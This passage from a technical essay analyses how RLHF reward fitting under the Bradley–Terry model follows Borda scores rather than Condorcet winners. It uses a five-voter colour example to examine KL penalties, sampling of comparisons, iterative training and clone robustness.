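A rival can overtake the Condorcet winner through sampling error, but it can also do so with unlimited data if no set of rewards fits all the votes. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a very small case. Five people rank three colours:

- 2 people: red, then green, then blue
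- 3 people: blue, then red, then green

Blue is the Condorcet winner, since three of the five voters prefer it to red and three prefer it to green. It is also the first choice of a majority, which a Condorcet winner need not be. The majority preferences rank the colours blue, red, green, so there is no cycle. The table shows how many voters hold each preference.

| Voters who prefer the row to the column | red | blue | green | Borda count |
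|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

The Borda count adds up each row. Red has the highest count because all five people prefer it to green, while blue gets only three votes against green. Dividing the counts by ten gives Borda scores of 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green.

### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda scores

Suppose every response has its own freely adjustable reward and the data contain every pair equally often. Suppose also that there are enough comparisons for the recorded shares to equal the true ones, and that the Bradley–Terry loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. The theorem is that, at this minimum, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

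The proof starts from a single pair. The loss for y against z is

−P(y ≻ z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z ≻ y)·log σ(r(z) − r(y)),

and its derivative with respect to r(y) is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must add up to zero for each response:

Σ_{z≠y} σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_{z≠y} P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is the response's Borda score multiplied by the number of opponents. So the fitted model matches every response's total support, though its predictions for individual pairs may be wrong.

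It remains to show that a larger total means a larger reward. The sums for two responses run over different opponents, so they are not directly comparable. Adding one half to both sides fixes this, because σ(0) = 1/2 is what the model predicts for a response against itself. Now the left-hand side is f(r(y)), where

f(t) = Σ_z σ(t − r(z))

runs over all the responses and is the same function for every y. Each term increases with t, so f does too. A response therefore has a higher reward exactly when its total is higher, which proves the theorem.

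The loss has a finite minimum unless the responses split into two groups such that nobody prefers a member of the second group to a member of the first. The colours don't split this way, even though everyone prefers red to green, because some people prefer green to blue and some prefer blue to red. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) removes the need for this condition by adding a small penalty on the squares of the rewards, which guarantees a single finite minimum. The penalty adds a positive multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side of the equation. This term also increases with r(y), so the argument still works.

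Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the totals to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. These early papers assumed that the model was true, in which case the Borda order and the majority order agree. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the result in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF. They studied what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The identity of the person choosing is one example, and pooling the colour votes hides it.

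### Solving for the three rewards

Set green's reward to 0 and write R and B for the rewards of red and blue. The conditions for red and blue are

σ(R − B) + σ(R) = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4,

σ(B − R) + σ(B) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

The condition for green follows from these two, because the three totals always add up to 3. Let s stand for σ(R − B), the predicted share preferring red to blue. Then σ(R) = 1.4 − s and σ(B) = 0.2 + s. Converting each share to log-odds gives one equation in one unknown:

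log[s/(1 − s)] = log[(1.4 − s)/(s − 0.4)] − log[(0.2 + s)/(0.8 − s)].

The solution is s ≈ 0.576, so red's reward is about 1.546 and blue's about 1.241. Red leads by 0.305.

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| red over green | 100% | 82.4% |
| blue over green | 60% | 77.6% |
| blue over red | 60% | 42.4% |

All three predictions are wrong by 17.6 percentage points. With three responses, the errors must be the same size because each response takes part in two comparisons and its two errors have to cancel. The model underestimates red's support against green, so it must overestimate red's support against blue. Blue's real support against red is only 10 points above an even split, so an error of 17.6 points is enough to reverse the result.

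Without green, the fit would be exact. Blue would beat red 60 to 40, and its reward would be 0.405 higher than red's. With green in the comparisons, blue's reward is 0.305 lower than red's, although no voter has changed their mind about red and blue. The rule therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the result between two options to depend only on how voters rank those two.

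With more alternatives of this kind, even a much larger majority's favourite can lose. Suppose there are m responses, and a share q of people rank blue first and red second, while everyone else ranks red first and blue last. Blue's Borda count per voter is (m − 1)q and red's is m − 1 − q, so red gets the higher reward whenever q is below 1 − 1/m. This threshold is two thirds with three responses and 90% with ten, so a response that 89% of people rank first among ten can still come second. That is an extreme case, because the other 11% must all rank blue below the nine alternatives. But if the number of responses is unlimited, no majority short of unanimity guarantees the highest reward.

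### How blue's probability rises and then falls

The next table puts the fitted rewards into the Gibbs formula, starting from a reference policy that gives each colour one chance in three.

| β | red | blue | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 35% | 34% | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 23% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 95.5% | 4.5% | under 0.1% |
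| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Red is more probable than blue in every row except the first, so modal consistency fails at every finite β. Limiting consistency also fails, because blue's probability tends to 0 instead of 1. Lowering β always gave the Condorcet winner more of the answers when it had the highest reward, but here it gives blue fewer once β is below a certain point.

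As β falls, blue's share of the answers first rises as it gains from green, then falls as it loses to red. Blue's odds relative to green are exp(1.241/β), which grow as β falls, and its odds relative to red are exp(−0.305/β), which shrink. The reward gap between blue and green is four times the gap between red and blue, so the first effect is stronger while green still has a reasonable share. Once green's share is small, nearly all of red's further gains come from blue.

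As β falls, blue's probability rises until the policy's average reward reaches blue's own reward of 1.241. The average starts at 0.93 and climbs as red becomes more common. The two are equal when 0.305 times red's probability equals 1.241 times green's, which means red is 4.07 times as probable as green. This happens at β = 1.546/ln 4.07 ≈ 1.10, where blue's probability peaks at 37.8%. At β ≈ 0.46 it is back to one third, and below that the model produces blue, the majority's favourite, less often than it did before training.

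Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe a model trained with a KL penalty as a middle point between the pretrained model and one that always gives the response with the highest win rate. That description is misleading for blue, whose probability is higher at β = 1.1 than in either of those models. Blue stays less likely than red at every β, but with a moderate penalty the model still answers blue over a third of the time.

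The KL coefficients in recent papers are mostly far below this peak. At β = 0.1, blue would get 98% of the answers if people had compared only red and blue. With green also in the comparisons, blue gets 4.5%, even though the trained model almost never answers "green". At β = 0.01, blue's probability is less than one in ten trillion. A different reference policy can change which colour is most frequent at a given β, but as β approaches 0, the policy still converges to red if the reference policy gives red a nonzero probability.

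Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the limiting case on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one voter at random, and trained one copy of Gemma on them as a reward model. They then trained another copy against that reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the KL coefficient set to 0. The trained model gave red with probability close to 1. When they repeated the experiment with only red and blue, the trained model almost never gave red.

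The first result is unlikely to be due to chance, since red's lead in Borda score is nearly five times its standard error with about 680 comparisons per pair. But the experiment covers only the right choice of reward and the endpoint of training, in a setting where the answer is a single word. It does not test the rise in blue's probability at larger β, which comes from the formula.

### Whether light training always helps a Condorcet winner

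Blue's early rise suggests a general rule that a little training helps the Condorcet winner, even if a lot of training hurts it. The rule is true if the reward is the Borda score itself. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against each opponent, so under even sampling its Borda score is above one half. The average Borda score of all responses is one half, because the two vote shares in each comparison add up to one.

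*An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* expresses the same fact with majority margins, defining a response's score as the sum of its margins over all the others. The scores always sum to zero. For the colours they are +4 for red, +2 for blue and −6 for green. A Condorcet winner's margins are all positive, so its score is above the average of zero. Weak optimisation from an even reference policy raises the probability of every response with an above-average reward, so it would raise the Condorcet winner's probability.

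RLHF, however, uses the fitted Bradley–Terry reward, which ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda score but spaces them differently. With more than three responses, one can therefore be above average on one scale and below average on the other, but this cannot happen with three. Let one response's reward exceed the Condorcet winner's by u, and let the Condorcet winner's exceed the third's by v. The winner's total support is σ(−u) + σ(v) = 1 − σ(u) + σ(v), which is above the average of 1 only if v is greater than u. Its reward minus the average reward is (v − u)/3, so its reward is then above average too.

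With more responses the rule can fail. Take 100 people and eleven responses: c, x and nine others.

- 51 people: c, then x, then the nine others
- 49 people: x, then the nine others, then c

Suppose people are evenly divided about the order of the nine. The Condorcet winner is c, with 51% against every opponent, and its Borda score is 0.51. If the nine others have reward 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.24 for c and 2.95 for x. The average of all eleven rewards is 0.29, above c's. The very high reward of x raises the average reward more than x's Borda score raises the average Borda score, because a Borda score cannot exceed 1.

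With an even reference policy, c therefore loses probability from the start, falling from 9.1% before training to 4.3% at β = 1. It never recovers, because the average reward only rises as β falls. Light training does not always help the Condorcet winner under RLHF, although it did in the colour vote.

### When the reward depends on shared features

So far every response has had its own adjustable reward. A real reward model calculates the reward from features of the text, so changing the reward of one response also changes the rewards of similar ones. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple version in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's known features and training chooses only the weights.

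Ge and colleagues consider two requirements. Pairwise majority consistency extends Condorcet's test from the winner to the whole ranking. If some choice of weights gives a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted rewards must give that ranking. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. They prove that fitting weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both requirements, even when every voter ranks all the responses and every pair is compared equally often.

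Free rewards already fail the first requirement in the colours example, where the majority order is blue, red, green but the rewards put red first. They do satisfy the second. If everyone ranks y above z, then anyone who prefers z to a third response also prefers y to it. So y gets at least as many votes as z against every third response, and it gets every vote against z, which gives it a higher Borda score. Violations of unanimity therefore come from sharing the weights.

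In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulates their counterexample with specific numbers. Each response has two features. The three main responses are a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. The near-copy of c is c′, at (−0.01, 0.02). Sixty percent of voters value both features equally. The other 40% dislike the first feature and don't care about the second. Both groups prefer c′ to c, the larger group because c′ has a higher second feature and the smaller group because c′ has a lower first feature.

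If everyone answers without error, the best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for the first feature and almost 0 for the second. Everybody prefers c′ to c, but these weights reflect neither group's reason for doing so. Because c′ has slightly less of the first feature, it gets a slightly lower reward than c.

Rawat's simulation adds noise to the choices. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the fitted rewards broke both requirements in all thirty runs. But response a, the favourite of the 60% majority and so the Condorcet winner, came first most often. The violation is at the bottom of the ranking and is small. Without noise, the reward for c′ is less than 0.003 below the reward for c, so from an even reference policy at β = 0.1, the model would produce c only about 3% more often than c′. The theorem shows that unanimity is not guaranteed, which is a serious theoretical defect, but this example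 does not show a Condorcet winner losing because of the features.

Restricting the reward model can even help a Condorcet winner. Suppose the model's features cannot distinguish red from green, so both must have the same reward. Blue beats each of them 60 to 40, so its fitted reward is 0.405 above theirs, and the policy's probability of choosing blue approaches 1 as β falls. In this example, the restricted model satisfies limiting consistency, which the model that can distinguish all three colours fails.

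This is a simple case of the trade-off in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026). The paper splits a reward model's excess loss, which is its loss above the lowest that any predictor could achieve, into two parts. One part comes from differences between responses that the features miss. The other comes from conflicts between comparisons that no single reward could reproduce, and finer features can increase it by exposing more of them.

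For the colours, merging red and green leaves an average excess loss of 0.23 per pair, all of the first kind. Separating them reduces the excess to 0.11, all of the second kind. So the reward model that predicts people's choices better ranks the Condorcet winner second. A developer who picks reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons would have no reason to notice, because that measure does not distinguish a reversed majority from any other error. The model that separates all three colours also predicts more choices correctly, 67% on average, compared with 57% for the model that merges red and green and has to guess between them.

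Dong and colleagues also note that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reweight the Bradley–Terry loss so that the fitted rewards satisfy both of Ge and colleagues' requirements. Ge and colleagues restore majority consistency by counting only which side won each pair.

### The case for red

Red is not obviously the wrong answer. Two voters put it first and three put it second, while two of the five put blue last. Red's average position is 1.6 and blue's is 1.8. If the five had to paint a shared room, many people would think red was the better compromise.

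Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of Borda, which favours widely acceptable responses over those that a narrow majority supports and everyone else strongly opposes. They also give the standard criticism that Borda can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. Both descriptions are plausible for a chatbot. An answer that nobody objects to is a good aim when a user asks about a sensitive subject, but a poor one when they ask for a poem.

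The economist Eric Maskin gives a more formal defence in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024). He argues that independence of irrelevant alternatives is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people hold their preferences. His weaker condition lets the result between two options also depend on how many other options each voter ranks between them. The Borda count is the only voting rule that satisfies this condition together with several others that most familiar voting rules satisfy.

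Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates by adding a condition that small changes in voters' preferences must not have too large an effect. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines rules other than Borda's that become possible when the requirements are relaxed.

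In the colour vote, the two people who prefer red to blue rank green between those colours, while the three who prefer blue to red rank nothing between them. On Maskin's view, green's position is evidence that the first two feel more strongly about that choice than the other three do. If the first two had ranked green last, everyone would still have the same preference between red and blue, but blue would win the Borda count by 8 to 7. So green is relevant to the choice between red and blue, provided that its position measures strength of preference.

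That proviso is the weak point, because the Borda count treats every step in a ranking as the same size for every person. If each person's first choice has a value of 1 and their last choice a value of 0, red has a value of 1 for two people and s for the other three. Red's total is then 2 + 3s and blue's is 3, so red's total is higher only if s is above one third. Borda's equal steps set s to one half, which puts red ahead. But if the three blue supporters love blue and find red barely better than green, s is close to 0 and blue is a much better choice.

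They choose blue over red, blue over green and red over green whether s is 0.1 or 0.9. The condition that s exceed one third also assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to all five people, which cannot be inferred from comparisons either. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that when people simply choose the response they value more, the same shares can come from populations with different average values. They suggest that richer data could help, including how long people take to choose, which may indicate how much they care.

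Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the Borda count misses a strong preference. A company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions, and asks its users which answers they find more helpful. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Leaving it out is slightly better for them and much worse for the students who need the money. With only two answers to compare, users can't show a strong preference by ranking other answers between them, so the Borda count is just the majority vote. Averaging the value of each answer across users could give the opposite result, but that requires people to report how much they value each answer, not just which one they prefer.

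The defence also assumes that people answer honestly, but the Borda count gives them a reason not to, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for RLHF generally. Suppose two of the three blue supporters say they prefer green to red. Red's count falls from 7 to 5, green's rises from 2 to 4, and blue wins with its original 6. The two supporters get their first choice by exaggerating their dislike of red, the compromise. In the reward model, their false answers would then count as evidence of a stronger preference for blue.

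## How the reference policy changes the winner in the three-colour vote

The calculations so far for the five voters used a reference policy that gave each colour the same probability, and comparisons that covered each pair equally often. Real models give some responses higher probability than others, which can affect the vote in two ways. Each colour's final probability includes its reference probability as a factor. The reference policy also often generates the responses that people compare, which changes the rewards.

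### A head start for blue

Suppose first that people still compare every pair equally often, so the rewards stay at 1.546 for red, 1.241 for blue and 0 for green. In the Gibbs formula, blue's odds against red are the reference odds multiplied by exp(−0.305/β). Blue is therefore more probable than red exactly when

π_ref(blue)/π_ref(red) > exp(0.305/β).

The right-hand side is the head start blue needs. It is 1.36 to 1 at β = 1, 1.84 to 1 at β = 0.5, 21 to 1 at β = 0.1, about 26,000 to 1 at β = 0.03, and about 18 trillion to 1 at β = 0.01.

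If the reference policy answers blue 50% of the time and red and green 25% each, blue starts twice as probable as red. Blue is then more probable than red under the optimal policy whenever β is above 0.305/ln 2, or about 0.44.

| β | red | blue | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| 1 | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 37% | 0.1% |
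| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | under 0.1% |

Here a stronger penalty helps the Condorcet winner. When the Bradley–Terry model held, a stronger penalty could only hurt the Condorcet winner, which had the highest reward. The next table lists the four possible cases for a Condorcet winner and one rival.

| | The reference policy favours the Condorcet winner | The reference policy favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
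| The Condorcet winner has the higher reward | Winner leads at every β | Winner leads only if β is small enough |
| The rival has the higher reward | Winner leads only if β is large enough | Rival leads at every β |

The penalty helps blue only because the model started out favouring blue, and it would help any other colour in the same way. If the reference policy answered green half the time and red and blue a quarter of the time each, green would be the most frequent answer at every β above 2.23, although all five voters prefer red to green.

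So the rule is not neutral. Suppose all five voters swap red and blue on their ballots, making red the Condorcet winner. With the blue-heavy reference policy at β = 1, blue got 55% and red 37% on the original ballots, so a neutral rule would now give red 55%. Instead, red gets 25% and blue still leads with 68%.

Some voting rules favour the status quo on purpose, such as the two-thirds majority needed to change a constitution. The KL penalty does this too, but the people who write a two-thirds rule choose which option to favour, while which answers the KL penalty favours is mostly a by-product of the model's earlier training.

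### How often green appears in the comparisons

Developers can choose which responses people compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, by Chen, He and colleagues (2026), models this choice with a sampling distribution, written w here. For each comparison, the developers draw two responses independently from w, so the probability of comparing y and z is proportional to w(y)·w(z). In practice, w may be the reference policy, an earlier version of the model, or a mixture of several models.

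The argument that linked the fitted rewards to the Borda scores still works with these weights. At the minimum of the loss, the predicted and actual shares for each response y must satisfy

w(y)·Σ_z w(z)·[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0.

The factor w(y) cancels, so how often y itself appears doesn't matter to its own equation. What matters is how often it meets each opponent. As Halpern and colleagues show in their version of the proof, the rewards then rank the responses by a weighted Borda score,

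S(y) = Σ_z w(z)·P(y ≻ z),

where a response counts as having a 50% share against itself. For red and blue, the scores are

S(red) = 0.5·w(red) + 0.4·w(blue) + 1·w(green),

S(blue) = 0.6·w(red) + 0.5·w(blue) + 0.6·w(green).

Subtracting gives −0.1·w(red) − 0.1·w(blue) + 0.4·w(green). The three weights add up to 1, so this simplifies to

S(red) − S(blue) = 0.5·w(green) − 0.1.

Green always scores below blue, so blue only has to outscore red to get the highest reward. Blue does 10 points better than red against an opponent that is red or blue, and 40 points worse against green. These effects balance when red and blue together appear four times as often as green. Blue therefore gets the highest reward exactly when green makes up less than 20% of the sampled responses, however the developers divide the rest between red and blue.

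So the sampling rate of a colour that cannot win determines which of the other two wins. The table below shows the size of this effect, with the remaining samples split equally between red and blue. The last column uses an even reference policy in the Gibbs formula.

| Green's share of sampled responses | Reward lead | Blue's probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | red by 1.10 | under 0.1% |
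| 33% | red by 0.31 | 4.5% |
| 20% | tie | 50% |
| 10% | blue by 0.21 | 89% |
| close to 0 | blue by 0.41 | 98% |

If the reference policy also does the sampling, it affects both the rewards and the final probabilities. As β shrinks, its direct effect on the final probabilities fades because the rewards outweigh it. Its effect on the rewards doesn't fade, since it determines which response has the highest reward. With this sampling, limiting Condorcet consistency holds in the colour vote if the reference policy produces all three colours and gives green less than 20%. The blue-heavy policy above doesn't meet this condition because it produces green 25% of the time. Although it favours blue over red by two to one, the comparisons it generates give red the highest reward.

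Developers don't always draw both responses from the same distribution. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, for any mixture of pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss is, apart from constants, the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted splits. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears, so minimising the loss favours accuracy on frequent pairs over rare ones.

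For the colours, this leads to an exact rule. Let n_rb, n_rg and n_bg be the numbers of red–blue, red–green and blue–green comparisons. Suppose red and blue end up with equal rewards. The model then predicts 50% for red over blue, which is 0.1 too high. Red's errors must cancel once each is multiplied by its number of comparisons, so the model must underestimate red against green by 0.1·n_rb/n_rg. For the same reason, it must overestimate blue against green by 0.1·n_rb/n_bg. The actual shares against green are 1 for red and 0.6 for blue, while the predicted shares are equal, so these two errors add up to 0.4. A tie therefore needs

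1/n_rg + 1/n_bg = 4/n_rb,

and blue gets the higher reward when the left side is larger. If nobody compares green with one of the other colours, blue comes first. If nobody compares red with blue, red comes first without ever facing the colour that would beat it. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar example in which there is no Condorcet winner, and leaving one pair out of the data settles which response gets the highest reward.

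### When the choice of pairs matters

Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution always makes the Condorcet winner come first. They study identity preference optimisation (IPO), a training method that skips the Bradley–Terry model and uses the weighted score S(y) as the reward. For every distribution w that gives all responses some probability, they construct a vote over three responses in which the Condorcet winner does not come first. As in the colour vote, the Condorcet winner beats both rivals narrowly, while one rival beats the other by a huge margin. Fitted Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses in the same order as S, so the result also applies to ordinary RLHF with freely adjustable rewards.

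Chen and colleagues also prove that for every vote with a Condorcet winner, some w puts the winner first. Their proof uses a w under which nearly every sampled response is the Condorcet winner c. Any other response then scores close to its share against c, which is below one half, while c scores close to one half. But choosing this w requires knowing the winner. They suggest estimating people's preferences from earlier comparisons and adjusting the sampling accordingly, but leave the method to future work.

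Chen and colleagues call preferences strongly transitive if the responses have a majority order and, for any three responses ranked x, y, z in that order, the share preferring x to z is at least as large as the shares preferring x to y and y to z. Every sampling distribution then gives rewards in the majority order. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition, and so do many others. The colour preferences don't satisfy it. Their majority order is blue, red, green, and red beats green with 100%, so blue would also need 100% against green, but it gets only 60%.

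The size of the reward gaps is more sensitive to the sampling than their order is. According to another of their theorems, DPO has the same optimum for every w only if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Otherwise, the sampling affects the policy even with unlimited data.

Some evidence suggests that real comparisons fall outside this exact case. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two language models' answers. The log-odds of the votes did not add up consistently around loops of three or more models, and the discrepancy was larger than chance would explain, so no set of scores could reproduce them. However, the analysis compared whole models rather than responses to one prompt, and the inconsistency may not be large enough to change the winner.

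Xing's explanation also suggests another reading of red's large margin over green. People notice some differences more easily than others, so a lopsided vote may reflect an obvious difference instead of an important one. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, and the majority gets all three comparisons right. But people are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and B. B therefore beats C by so much that the fitted rewards place B above A. The same arithmetic puts red above blue, but Xing's example requires no disagreement about which answer is best.

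### Fresh comparisons from the trained model

Many developers train a model, collect comparisons of its new answers, and train again, which is called online or iterative training. In the colour vote, iterative training can change the winner after one round.

With an even reference policy, even sampling and β = 1, the trained policy answers red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. Suppose the developers then discard the old comparisons, draw new pairs from this policy and ask the same five people. Green's share is below 20%, so blue now gets the highest reward. The fitted Bradley–Terry rewards are 1.70 for blue, 1.51 for red and 0 for green. If the KL penalty still uses the original even policy as its reference, the next model answers blue 50% of the time, red 41% and green 9%.

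Training on the first set of comparisons favoured red but also made green rare, which removed the reason for red's advantage. A lower β makes the reversal sharper. At β = 0.1, blue's probability goes from 4.5% after the first round to 98% after the second. With further rounds at β = 1, the probabilities settle at about 48% for blue, 40% for red and 12% for green. Green stays under 20%, so blue keeps the highest reward.

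This depends on details that might seem like bookkeeping.

- If the developers keep the old comparisons and add an equal number of new ones, red and blue are almost exactly tied.
- If the penalty refers to the latest policy instead of the original one, red still leads after the second round, by 52% to 46%, and blue overtakes it only in the third.
- If only one response in each pair comes from the new policy and the other comes from the reference policy, as in the model of iterative RLHF in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), red keeps the highest reward at β = 1. The rule for n_rb, n_rg and n_bg puts blue first only if β was below about 0.53 in the first round.

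There is a general reason to expect fresh comparisons to help. Suppose the model almost always gives some response x that is not the Condorcet winner. If the new comparisons are drawn from the model's answers, nearly every opponent is x, so x scores close to one half. The Condorcet winner beats x, so it scores more than one half. Therefore x can't keep the highest reward in these comparisons while it dominates the model's answers.

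But the response that replaces x need not be the Condorcet winner. Suppose c, the Condorcet winner, beats each of x, y and z by 51 to 49, while x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 90 to 10. If the model almost always answers x, z gets the highest reward in the new comparisons, about 0.9 compared with 0.51 for c. With a small β, the next model answers z, the one after that y, and then x again, so c never becomes the usual answer.

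More is known about IPO, whose reward has a simple formula. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that always draws both responses from the current policy. It proves that this training can settle only at the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred response, each with a KL penalty. At that equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. For the colours with an even reference policy, blue leads at the equilibrium whenever β is below about 0.43, and its probability tends to 1 as β tends to 0. Lowering β makes green rarer in the policy, and therefore in the comparisons drawn from it, which helps blue, whereas lowering β eventually eliminated blue when the comparisons were a fixed, evenly sampled set.

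Calandriello and colleagues also show that online DPO generally does not share this equilibrium. Even when a method has the equilibrium, training may not reach it. Chen and colleagues give a condition under which repeated IPO always converges. In the colour vote, with the original reference policy and all pairs drawn from the current model, the condition holds when β is above about 0.26. If each new policy fully replaces the reference policy, the condition never holds, and they prove that the policy keeps oscillating for some votes with majority cycles.

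When preferences are strictly strongly transitive, they prove that the same replacement makes the top response's probability tend to 1, which they treat as a failure because the model loses variety. They observed both patterns in simulations based on HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated model responses, using 118 votes with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They calculated the preference shares from the ratings instead of asking people to compare the responses. The colour vote has a majority order but isn't strongly transitive, so it belongs to neither group, and these simulations don't show how often fresh comparisons restore a winner like blue.

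Small values of β also cause a practical problem. At β = 0.1, the first trained model answers green about once in five million attempts, so a real dataset would contain no comparisons with green. The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons, which would include some with green. Without them, green's next reward would depend on how the reward model generalises from other responses. If that reward were too high, green could become common again until people could vote against it.

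### More ways of saying green

The 20% threshold applies to the combined share of all responses that mean green. Suppose a dataset contains ten texts, each equally likely to appear in a comparison: five versions of "red", four of "blue" and one of "green". Green has 10% of the samples, so the blue texts get the highest reward. Adding two more versions of "green" raises its share to three out of twelve, or 25%, and red takes the lead. This happens even though the new texts add no new answer and all five voters prefer red to green.

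Such near-duplicates are called clones. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding them doesn't change the outcome. The Borda count is a standard example of a rule that isn't, and adding clones of the winning option can even make that option lose. For example, suppose there is one text for each colour and red has the highest reward. If we add three more versions of red, green's share of the texts falls from a third to a sixth, and blue wins.

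Clones make no difference if they only divide up probability that green already had. If a policy says green 11% of the time, the contest between red and blue is the same whether it uses one phrasing or twenty. Clones cause trouble when more phrasings mean more samples. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is likely with language models because they tend to express a few main ideas in many slightly different ways. The number of versions of each idea in the dataset depends on how developers sample and filter the responses, and may have little to do with what people prefer.

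In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a version of this requirement for reward models. If a new response is similar enough to an existing one, the two should get almost the same reward, and adding the new response should barely change the rewards of all the existing ones. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with a small penalty on large rewards, does not meet this requirement.

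As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together, and weight each response by the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. They then multiply each pair's term in the loss by the weights of both responses. In one of their examples, three responses are at three corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. When they add a clone next to it, the two together have a weight of 0.42. If each had a weight of 0.375, the total would be 0.75. They prove that the reweighted fit is robust to clones, provided that people's opinions change gradually across the space.

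Procaccia and colleagues illustrated this with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a language model, wrote the answers and simulated three types of people, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the original answers, the standard fit gave the highest average reward to answers about romance. When the researchers deliberately added clones, answers about art came first. The averages from the reweighted fit hardly changed. The researchers note that this example doesn't show how often clones cause trouble in practice.

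Robustness to clones does not make the rule Condorcet consistent. The reweighted rewards still follow the weighted Borda score, with the new weights in place of the sampling rates. If red, blue and green each occupy a third of the space, green's weight is a third and red gets the highest reward, however many versions of each colour the dataset contains. Blue gets the highest reward only if green's region is less than a fifth of the space, so the winner depends on the geometry. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for a particular way of representing texts and measuring the distance between them, so developers still have to decide which responses count as similar.

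Another approach is to choose which comparisons to collect. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also consider rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features, which can contradict a unanimous preference. They trace the problem partly to the data, because differences between responses that are larger or come up more often have more influence on the weights. If comparisons cover all directions in the feature space equally and the two responses are always the same distance apart, then under some further assumptions the rewards respect every unanimous preference. The ranking can still contradict the majority, although Dong and colleagues attribute a stronger guarantee to the paper.

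More flexible reward models do not guarantee the two requirements either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. They also prove that unanimity can fail when the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer, at any fixed width of two or more and with suitable limits on the size of its parameters.

### Counting answers instead of texts

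Clones also complicate the definition of a Condorcet winner. If people are evenly split between two ways of saying blue, neither beats the other by majority, so the vote has no Condorcet winner even though most people prefer blue to red and to green. If 51% of people slightly prefer one phrasing, that phrasing becomes the Condorcet winner, so a small difference in style decides whether the vote has one.

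It makes more sense to treat each candidate as a group of texts that give the same answer. The group's probability is the total probability of its texts, and the share of people who prefer it to another group is an average over pairs of texts, one from each group. Procaccia and colleagues suggest something similar because, when a model writes new responses for every comparison, each text may appear only once, which is too few times to estimate how many people prefer it to another text. Grouping the texts gives enough comparisons for an estimate.

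Grouping texts doesn't remove the effect of sampling, because green still has to stay below 20%. It also requires someone to decide which texts count as the same answer. Merging red and green into one group would put blue first at any sampling rate, as happened with the reward model that could not distinguish them. Dong and colleagues emphasise that a reward model groups texts implicitly, through its internal representation of them. In their experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot answers, the representation that best predicted preferences often had an intermediate level of detail.

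## When each comparison carries only a majority label

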